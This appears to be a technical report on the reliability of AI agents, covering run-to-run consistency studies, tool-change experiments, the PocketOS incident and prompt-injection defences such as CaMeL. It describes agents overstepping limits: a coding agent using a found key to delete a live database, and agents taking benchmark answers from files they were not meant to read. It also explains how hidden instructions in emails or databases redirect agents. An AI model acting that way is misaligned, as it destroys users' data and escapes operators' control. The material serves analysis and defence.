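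Averaged over both sets of tasks, the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can score well by failing consistently. The least accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.80 for consistency although it succeeded in only 16.7% of runs, while the most accurate scored 0.85 and succeeded in 80%.

The airline results for individual models show the same thing. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that this small model from 2024 succeeded in 20.5% of runs, with a consistency of 0.76. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% and 0.80, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.83. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its consistency would have been about 0.48, so it is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.83 means that between 18% and 27%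 of the tasks had mixed results.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They are right about consistency, but their conclusion depends on counting repeated failure as reliable. For a customer who needs the right refund every time, the improvement is large. That customer cares about how often all five attempts succeed (pass^5), which can't exceed the success rate and so was at most about 20% for Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-5.5, at least 73% of tasks had the same result in all five attempts, and most of those must have been successes, because its success rate was 79.5%.

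### Smaller models and changed conditions

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google allows a direct comparison, since Google sells a smaller Flash model alongside each larger Pro model:

| Model | Airline tasks: success rate | Airline tasks: consistency | GAIA: success rate | GAIA: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 46.7% | 0.73 |
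| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 52.5% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 76.2% | 0.83 |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. The evidence for this is weak. On 26 tasks, a difference of 0.07 amounts to about two tasks changing from the same result on every run to an almost even split, and the difference nearly disappears on GAIA. The figures do show that larger models are not always more consistent.

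The agents also varied in how they worked, tending to use the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. On a scale where 1 means identical, the 15 agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for their mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for the sequence. Costs varied too. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for resource use on GAIA implies that quantities such as cost and time typically differed from their average by more than a third.

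The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways and measured how much of its original success rate each agent kept. Success rates fell most when GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. With these requests, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original success rates, averaged over both sets of tasks. On GAIA alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69%.

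In another test, a program made some tool calls fail with errors such as time-outs. Most agents performed almost as well as without the errors, and Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with rewording. The test's design may explain part of this. The program makes 20% of calls fail, but according to the paper's pseudocode it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls.

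The remaining test changed the format of the tools, so that a field called `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. Most agents again kept nearly all of their success rate. This is encouraging for an operator whose supplier renames a field, but the tools' functions stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger changes, such as a new version of an interface. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, altered requests and injected faults in a single measure, so testers can see whether an agent that copes with each separately also copes with all of them together.

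An agent that could predict its failures could hand those tasks to a person. Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. They then paired every success with every failure and calculated how often the success had the higher rating. Guessing would give 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.52 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.41. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but most still can't identify which of their answers are wrong.

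The study also used GPT-4o to judge whether agents broke rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission. GPT-5.5 broke none in about 94% of airline tasks. Financial errors were the most common kind. Even if an agent completed all 130 runs without breaking a rule, that would be a weak guarantee, because the runs cover only 26 situations. If we count each situation as one test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 11% on the rate of rule-breaking in new tasks of the same kind.

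### Stable steps, varying details

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at what changes between runs. Six models were given 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. All ten tools were simulated and deterministic, so any variation had to start with the model.

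Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. One score measures how many tool names someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another only searches and sends, they differ by one step out of three and score 0.67. The other compares the details the agent passes to each tool. If two runs create a calendar event for the same person and date, but one calls it "Sync" and the other "Meeting", they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

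The average score was 0.87 for the tool sequence and 0.69 for the details. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the score for details from 0.72 to 0.52. This was a bigger effect than the choice of model had, so an operator can gain more consistency by writing clearer instructions than by switching models, at least among the six that Yagubyan tested.

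This sequence score is higher than any in the Princeton study, even though Yagubyan used a higher temperature. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Yagubyan's easy tasks needed about two tool calls on average and the hard ones about three, so there were few ways to reorder the calls. GAIA's hardest questions take six steps or more.

Yagubyan also found that a stable tool sequence was associated with success. Combinations of model and task with a sequence score of at least 0.90 succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the others 61.2%. The score for details had no significant link with success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in details is harmless. That conclusion is too broad, because the marking scheme checked only the details that mattered for each task. Changing a refund amount does harm, even though rewording a search often doesn't. In a sample of 36 failures by GPT-4o on τ-bench,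 Yao and colleagues found that wrong details or wrong information caused 55%.

Yagubyan recommends the sequence score as a sign of reliability that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An operator could use it to decide which tasks to inspect first, but would still need to check the results, because an agent that takes the same wrong steps every time scores 1.

### Replaying a recorded run

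Rerunning a task may not reproduce a failure, because the agent may well succeed the next time. Developers can instead record every run as it happens. A full recording contains each prompt, each model output, each tool call with its details and result, and the versions of all the software.

Developers can use such a recording in two ways. They can feed the saved model outputs to the surrounding code without running the model. Ordinary code then behaves as it did before, so a fault in how it reads the model's output or handles a time-out will reappear. Developers can also run the model again and answer its tool calls from the recording, which shows what a new model or a corrected instruction would do at the same point without touching a live database.

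The second method works only as long as the model makes the same calls as before. If the original agent looked up order 1001 and the new one searches for all of the customer's orders, the recording contains no result for that search, so the replay has to stop, invent a result or query the live system. Yagubyan's figures suggest that this will happen often. In 60% of cases where two runs differed, they diverged by the second tool call, and everything recorded after that point may be useless for the new run.

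Stored results also don't change in response to what the agent does. If the new run cancels an order and then looks it up, the recording may still show the order as active. A simulator such as the τ-bench database avoids this by computing each call's result from the current state. But somebody has to write the simulator, and it covers only the tools and rules they included.

Neither method can test a tool that was not connected when the recording was made. A recording also cannot show how a real customer would have replied to a different question, or whether two agents would both have paid out the same credit at the same moment. FoundationDB's developers could explore new orderings of events because their simulator controlled the whole system, but an agent's developers do not control its customers or the websites it reads.

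### Forecasting failures too rare for the tests

If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a thousand tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but it will happen about ten times a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate that uses the probabilities a language model gives to tokens. Testers can calculate the chance that a model will write a particular dangerous sentence in reply to a request by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, without waiting for the model to write it. A sentence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If the behaviour can take many forms, testers have to sample many replies to each request instead.

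The method then looks at how the highest of these probabilities grows as testers try more requests. It assumes that the extreme values follow a regular pattern, in which each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements. The exponent shrinks from 12 to 9, a factor of 3/4, and the other rows assume that this continues:

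| Number of requests | Highest probability for any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

After a thousand requests the danger looks negligible, but a million requests probably include one that produces the dangerous sentence about once in 6,000 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to errors. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁹·⁵, the figure in the last row would have been about eight times lower. Jones and colleagues use several of the highest values instead of two points. They found they could forecast rare behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

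This goes further than the rule of three, which can only put the failure rate below about 0.3% after a thousand tests without a failure. But it gives a forecast rather than a bound, because the pattern may not continue. Like the rule of three, it applies only if later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers or newly connected tools.

Testers can calculate the probability that a model will write a particular delete command in response to a given prompt, but an agent reaches that prompt only after a series of tool results and customer replies. To forecast how often an agent will delete something, testers would also need to know how often it gets into a situation where deletion seems like the next step.

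### Whether the destination is predictable

*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, is more optimistic about varying behaviour. It argues that agents take different paths because their surroundings vary, but that "we can predict where they'll end up", namely at their goal. An agent can search for a file that has moved, or read the error message and correct its request if an interface has changed. In the essay's example, an agent has to find the date of its user's graduation, which might be in an old email, a calendar or a photograph. It doesn't matter which source the agent uses, because there is only one right answer.

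Some of the evidence supports GitHub Next's description. Yagubyan's agents almost never wrote the same final message twice, but they completed 77% of their tasks correctly. The Princeton agents adjusted easily to renamed fields. The description is accurate for tasks that an agent solves every time.

Agents don't reliably reach the goal on tasks in general. On E-Bench, the best model reached the goal in all three attempts on only 59% of tasks. On another 29% it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so nobody can predict whether a given attempt at those tasks will succeed. GitHub Next says that agents pursue a goal by definition, but pursuing a goal doesn't ensure that an agent reaches it. The graduation example also assumes that the agent has enough access and time. A wrong date in that example does no lasting damage, whereas a customer-service agent often gets only one chance to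 change an order.

How an agent reaches its goal can matter even when it succeeds. While checking their GAIA results, Princeton's researchers found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. The correct answers were also in a file that the agents could open, though the researchers had meant to give them only the question. These agents got the right answer by using whatever they had access to, which GitHub Next praises. The researchers had to block the websites and remove the answers from the file, because nothing in the agents' instructions or tools had kept them out. GitHub Next adds that agents should act within the limits people set for them, but the researchers hadn't known that they needed to set any here.

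## PocketOS: a coding agent that found an unexpected access key

The agents that found GAIA's answer file used access that nobody had meant to give them, but they did no damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent that also had unintended access deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a company that rents out servers.

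### What happened

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. Instead of asking Crane, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers. It needed an access key, which works like a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the key for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. This deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

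The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its records.

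Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway recovered all of the customer's data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a key on the user's machine, that the key covered the whole account and that Railway deleted the volume as soon as it received the request. Railway probably saw only the request, not the session that led to it, so we have only Crane's word for the routine job, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the nine seconds and the claim that the agent's instructions told it not to do such things. News reports such as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attribute the story to Crane, and the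 AI Incident Database says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data.

### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also said it had broken its own rules. Many headlines called this reply a confession.

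A full log of the session would let investigators check some of the reply, such as whether the agent had opened the documentation, but not the guess. A model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any prompt, by continuing the text so far. After a disaster, an apology is a likely continuation whether or not it describes the cause. Asking again might have produced a different explanation.

The rule that the agent quoted forbids irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* warns that part of the reconstruction of the incident relies on the AI's own report, which may be incomplete or misleading.

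An experiment would give better evidence. With the full log and the same version of the model, investigators could restart the agent from the moment it encountered the mismatch, connect it to a simulated copy of Railway and run it a thousand times. If it deleted the volume in 700 runs, deletion was its usual response to that situation, whereas two deletions would suggest a rare one. Investigators could then remove the key or reword an instruction and see how the count changed. Nobody has published such a test of this incident.

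### Whether more determinism would have helped

Most of the steps that led to the deletion were already deterministic, or close to it:

| Step | What determined it | Would more determinism have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The login details don't match | Ordinary software | No, the same details would fail again |
| The agent decides to delete a volume instead of asking | The model, probably with random draws | Only by luck |
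| A search finds the key | Ordinary software and the files on the machine | No, the same search would find the same file |
| Railway accepts the key | Railway's permission rules | No, Railway would accept it every time |
| Railway deletes the volume immediately | Railway's deletion code | No, it would do so every time |

The agent's decision was the only step that may have involved chance. Running the model at temperature zero would probably have prevented the deletion that afternoon if deleting was an unlikely choice for the model, but would have made it almost certain if deleting was the most likely one. Nobody could have known which was the case without testing the model in that situation, and a slightly different error message might have changed the result.

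With a fixed seed, a repeatable server and a record of everything the agent read, investigators could have replayed the run exactly. They would need to run the agent with many different seeds to find out how common the behaviour is.

The seed would not have revealed the danger in advance. Crane did not know that the key could delete anything, so he had no reason to test the agent where it could find that key. Tests put no limit on failures in situations they leave out. A perfectly repeatable agent could have passed every test PocketOS ran and then deleted the database the first time it found the key.

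### Three things nobody had checked

Before the accident, Crane did not know what the model would do when something blocked its work, what the key allowed, or what Railway did when it received a deletion request. Only the first concerned AI, while the other two concerned ordinary software that treated every caller alike. Abdelwahab writes that Railway handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script.

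Crane could have settled both of those questions with one trial, by using the domain key to delete an empty test volume. He would have learned that the key allowed deletion and that the deletion was immediate. Because Railway's rules produced the same result each time, he would not have needed to repeat the trial until Railway changed them. A single trial of the agent would have shown much less, because the agent might have acted differently the next time.

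Nobody ran that trial because nobody suspected what it would show. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning when he created the key. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard also waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but requests sent by programs had no such delay. A customer who had only used the dashboard could reasonably have expected the same delay everywhere.

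Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer key was available. Crane complains that every Railway key has full powers. Abdelwahab lists keys restricted to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but the only permissions for particular actions he mentions are for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. A key for managing the live site's domains would have had to work in the live environment, so even a key restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the live volume.

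Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including deletions of backups. If the same agent now found the same key and sent the same request, the customer would have two days to undo the deletion. Neither this delay nor narrower permissions for keys depends on predicting what the model will do.

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), describes a case in July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. In September, an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). These reports can't be used to work out how often such accidents happen, because nobody counts the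 sessions in which an agent meets a similar problem and asks for help.

### Experiments with changed tools

Researchers have tested agents with unfamiliar tools. The format changes in the Princeton study barely affected most agents, but agents did worse when other researchers made larger changes.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took about 1,000 requests, each with a list of tools that included one correct choice. They then changed the correct tool without changing what it does. For example, they renamed `translateAmharic` to `lang_convert_amh` but left its description, "Translate text to Amharic language", as it was. In other versions they rewrote the description, renamed the details that the tool needs, or added tools with similar names and different functions. The table shows how often four recent models chose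 a wrong or non-existent tool:

| Model | Original tools | Correct tool renamed | Description rewritten | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

A new name alone made the error rate three to six times as high. These figures may overstate the risk in practice, because the models had to answer without reasoning first and got only one attempt. They also combine calls to tools that don't exist with calls to the wrong existing tool. The first kind usually just returns an error, which an agent can read and correct, while the second may change something.

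Qi and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' habits. They removed the list of tools and asked six open models ten times which tool they would call for each request. On average, a model's most common answer for a request made up between 61% and 78% of its answers. Unfamiliar tools caused more errors when the habit was stronger. With Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 18% on the fifth of requests with the weakest habits to 79% on the fifth with the strongest. When the tool matched the habit, the rate stayed near 5% throughout.

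Existing methods for reducing such errors made this worse. Qi and colleagues tried five, all tuned on the original tools. One of them, Gorilla, cut Llama's error rate on those tools from 22.7% to 13.2%, but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% when the correct tool had a new name. A developer who tested only with the original tools would have seen a clear improvement. Qi and colleagues also built a method that detects when the current list of tools conflicts with the model's habit and directs the model's attention to the list. This method reduced errors across all the versions.

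Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found much smaller effects. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 300 requests taken from conversations, then added outdated examples to the tools' descriptions, renamed the details that the tools need, or added a similar tool:

| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
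| Details renamed | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| A similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

The first two drops are about four and two requests out of 300. The score on the unchanged tools varied by three requests between runs, so these drops may be noise. Adding a similar tool lowered the score by about 14 requests. But each request originally came with only one tool, so the model could not choose the wrong one until the researchers added a second.

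The two studies got different results for renamed details, although both tested the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Qi and colleagues found that the share of calls with wrong details rose from 11.6% to 28.4% even when the model had picked the right tool. The severity of the changes probably explains much of the difference. Qi and colleagues replaced `passenger_count` with `pax_count` and `coordinates` with `geo_point`, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues used what they call mild changes in this test. Neither study drew its changes at random from real software updates, so neither shows how often an ordinary update will confuse an agent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their changes with 11 real ones published by Notion and Stripe. Nine of the real changes were the same or similar, and two were larger redesigns that their test doesn't cover.

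They also tested a repair in which ordinary code checks whether each call names an available tool and supplies the required details in the right form. If not, the code sends the errors back and the model tries again. With all the changes in place, this raised the score from 71.7% to 81.3%, while simply repeating the request gave 72.7%. The repaired score is higher than the score before the changes because the check also catches mistakes unrelated to them.

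The same check would have approved the request that deleted the PocketOS database, because the agent named a real operation, supplied a valid volume ID and used a key that Railway accepted.

### Experiments with faulty tools

At PocketOS, the trouble began when something the agent relied on stopped working. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models handled such failures, using 1,106 tasks with deliberately faulty tools. The tools timed out, lost part of the request, returned values in unexpected units or formats, or contradicted each other. Every task could still be solved correctly, for example by trying again or checking another source.

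The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and the worst, Kimi-K2.6, solved 21.2%. Five models also attempted 200 of the tasks with working tools and scored about 35 to 50 percentage points higher. Models did best when results were oddly formatted (58% solved on average) and worst when part of a request went missing (26%).

Most of the lost tasks were within the models' abilities. When the researchers told a model that had failed what was wrong with the tools, its score rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Ten extra rounds without that information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. So the models mainly struggled to work out what had gone wrong. After the first failed call, they most often tried the same tool again, and they stopped immediately less than 12% of the time.

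Tools that appear to work but return false information can also mislead agents. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, 14 models accepted the false result more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even stated the right answer there, but still went wrong. An operator therefore can't treat an expression of doubt as a safeguard.

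### Whether to use a tool at all

These experiments all measure whether an agent can use the tools it has been given to finish a task. The PocketOS agent could do that. It worked out how to call Railway's interface, found a working key and deleted the volume it meant to delete. Its mistake was using the key for a job that nobody had asked it to do.

The scoring in these tests may even favour that kind of behaviour. Every task in the tests by Tian and colleagues has a solution, so an agent that stops to ask for help fails, while one that keeps looking for another route may succeed. The researchers have also made sure that every available route is harmless. There is no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 learned to persist from tests like these, but a developer who chose a model by its score on them would not find out whether it stops when it should.

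Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *BENCH2ROBUST*. They simulated tool failures for seven models on ten sets of tasks, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They also created tasks in which every route is blocked and the agent should hand the problem to a person. They used these tasks in training but left them out of the main success scores, because existing tests give no credit for stopping correctly. They chose not to add a reward for stopping because it might teach agents to give up too early. That concern is reasonable, but the main scores don't measure whether an agent stops and hands the problem to a person when it should, which was the decision that mattered most at PocketOS.

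A more direct test could block the agent's normal way of doing a task, leave a working key in an unrelated file and record whether the agent uses it or asks first. Some versions would have to authorise the agent to use the key, or an agent that never used any key would get a perfect score. The versions would differ in what people had agreed to, which the agent can't learn by trying the key. Crane had created the PocketOS key to manage domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the database.

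## CaMeL and other limits enforced outside the model

An operator may not be able to predict from tests whether an agent will use a key it finds, but can decide what each key gives access to. More generally, engineers can leave a model's behaviour unpredictable and use ordinary deterministic code to control which of its actions take effect.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) applies this idea to software development. A coding agent may write a different patch on every run, provided that a fixed check of the tests, the changed files and any new dependencies decides whether a patch enters the product. Two patches with different code count as equivalent if they match on everything the check examines. The check has to come before any step that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, because checking the finished patch would be too late.

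*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which uses the same idea against *prompt injection*. In this attack, somebody hides instructions for an agent in text it will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack can work because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Willison writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of its text and only read the rest.

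### A plan written before anyone opens the email

CaMeL builds on Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed dividing the work between two language models. One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds labels and checks:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, files or web pages.
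2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model. This model returns a value in a form that the program has specified, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
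5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code looks at the tool, the details and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user.

In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The plan looks roughly like this:

```
email   ← get_last_email()
address ← ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", email)
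send_email(to: address, text: "Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

Suppose that an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email. The result depends on what the instruction asks for:

| Hidden instruction | Ordinary agent | Two models without labels | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole inbox to a stranger | May do it | Can't, because the plan has no such step | Can't, for the same reason |
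| Use a stranger's address as Bob's | May send the reminder to the stranger | May send the reminder to the stranger | Refuses or asks the user, because the address came from the email |

The second row shows the weakness that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the two-model design. A misdirected reminder does little damage, but if the user had asked to send Bob a confidential document, it could have gone to the wrong person in the same way.

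CaMeL doesn't work out which address is genuine. Bob's real address would also come from the email and have the same label, so if he isn't among the user's trusted contacts, the system refuses to use that address too, or asks the user about it.

An attacker can still influence what happens within the plan. If the plan is to cancel a booking when an email says the meeting is off and to send a reminder otherwise, whoever wrote the email decides which happens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) write in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can steer the program among existing branches but can't add new ones.

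This protects the user only if the plan is reasonably narrow. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) gave CaMeL a task in which the user wanted it to read a file and follow the instructions there. The planning model wrote a loop that interpreted those instructions and could call any of the tools, so an attacker who controlled the file's contents could choose which tools to call. Two attacks succeeded this way with CaMeL's policies switched off.

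### The tasks CaMeL loses

The standard test for such defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks involving email, banking, Slack and travel. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of them, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later studies found a much larger drop in performance. *Trident* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), which each present a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 longer tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. *Trident* also introduced ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, most of which require the agent to take part of its plan from an email or file.

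| Test and model | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Tasks solved without a defence | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 (*Trident*) | 42% | 83% | None of 909 |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Trident*) | 46% | 87% | None of 909 |
| AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | 30% | – | None of 629 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 0% | 53% | None of 560 |
| ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 (*Trident*) | 7% | About 86% | None |

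Differences in models, software and policies probably explain why the AgentDojo figures range from 30% to 77%. Garby and colleagues found that switching the policies on roughly halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, to 37.5%. It also stopped every attack, including those that had succeeded without the policies.

Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call, so writing the plan first is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through steps already in the plan, and stopping it depends on the labels and policies.

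On AgentDyn, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks but also completed no tasks. A request such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for" shows why. The task is described only in the email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. In 1,215 runs on ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task 116 times. In 574 runs its policy refused a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the reading model failed to extract what the program needed.

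### Later designs

*Trident* lets some information from the email reach the planning model. The planner may ask the reading model questions that have a fixed list of possible answers, such as "Does the email contain an invoice?", and ordinary code adds up how much the answers could reveal. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among eight suppliers counts as three. Signals such as a refused call count too, because an attacker may be able to cause them. If the two limits are β and σ bits, and everything outside the attacker's control stays the same, the attacker can choose between at most

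2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. With ten bits in total, that is 1,024. Every action must also pass a policy that an administrator wrote in advance. The proofs are machine-checked.

The limit was loose in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals, and 24 bits allow about 17 million courses of action. *Trident* attributes its good results to keeping the raw text away from the planner, to the policies and to user review. On attacked ReplanInject runs, it completed 54% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about 10% and 9% for CaMeL.

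In these runs, no attack succeeded if the user noticed and rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. The system asked for approval about once per run, and fewer than one request in ten showed an attack, so a user could easily get into the habit of approving every request.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. A company might require someone's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search every path. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planning model, which tries again.

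No checker could do this for every program in ordinary Python, but CaMeL's restricted version leaves out features such as unlimited loops. CaMeLoT also treats each remaining loop as if it might run any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database and another sent messages. The coordinating agent put a summary of the data into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request. An instruction hidden in the database then changed the messaging agent's plan. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached to the data.

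In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the repaired version. On a separate set of office and industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The repair lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. Better models may therefore lose less performance when they plan without seeing the data, though no model can plan for a request that only the email contains.

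### Permissions, isolation and fixed workflows

CaMeL is one of several ways to put the decision in ordinary code:

| Approach | What the code fixes | What the model still decides | Tasks it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan and where data may go | The plan's content, before reading any data | Those whose next step depends on a text |
| Narrow permissions | Which tools it may call, with which details | Which permitted calls to make | Those that turn out to need another permission |
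| Isolated environment | Which files and networks are within reach | Anything inside the environment | Those that need something outside |
| Fixed workflow | Every step and branch | Which branch to take | All those that nobody foresaw |

With narrow permissions, the agent can read the email and change its plan, but ordinary code checks each action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". A language model writes the rules for each task and may propose changes as the agent gets more information. A deterministic solver checks whether a change would allow any new actions. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect immediately, and others need approval.

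Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the model that proposes changes reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so the protection depends on who approves them. In the ReplanInject tests, where all proposals were approved automatically, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

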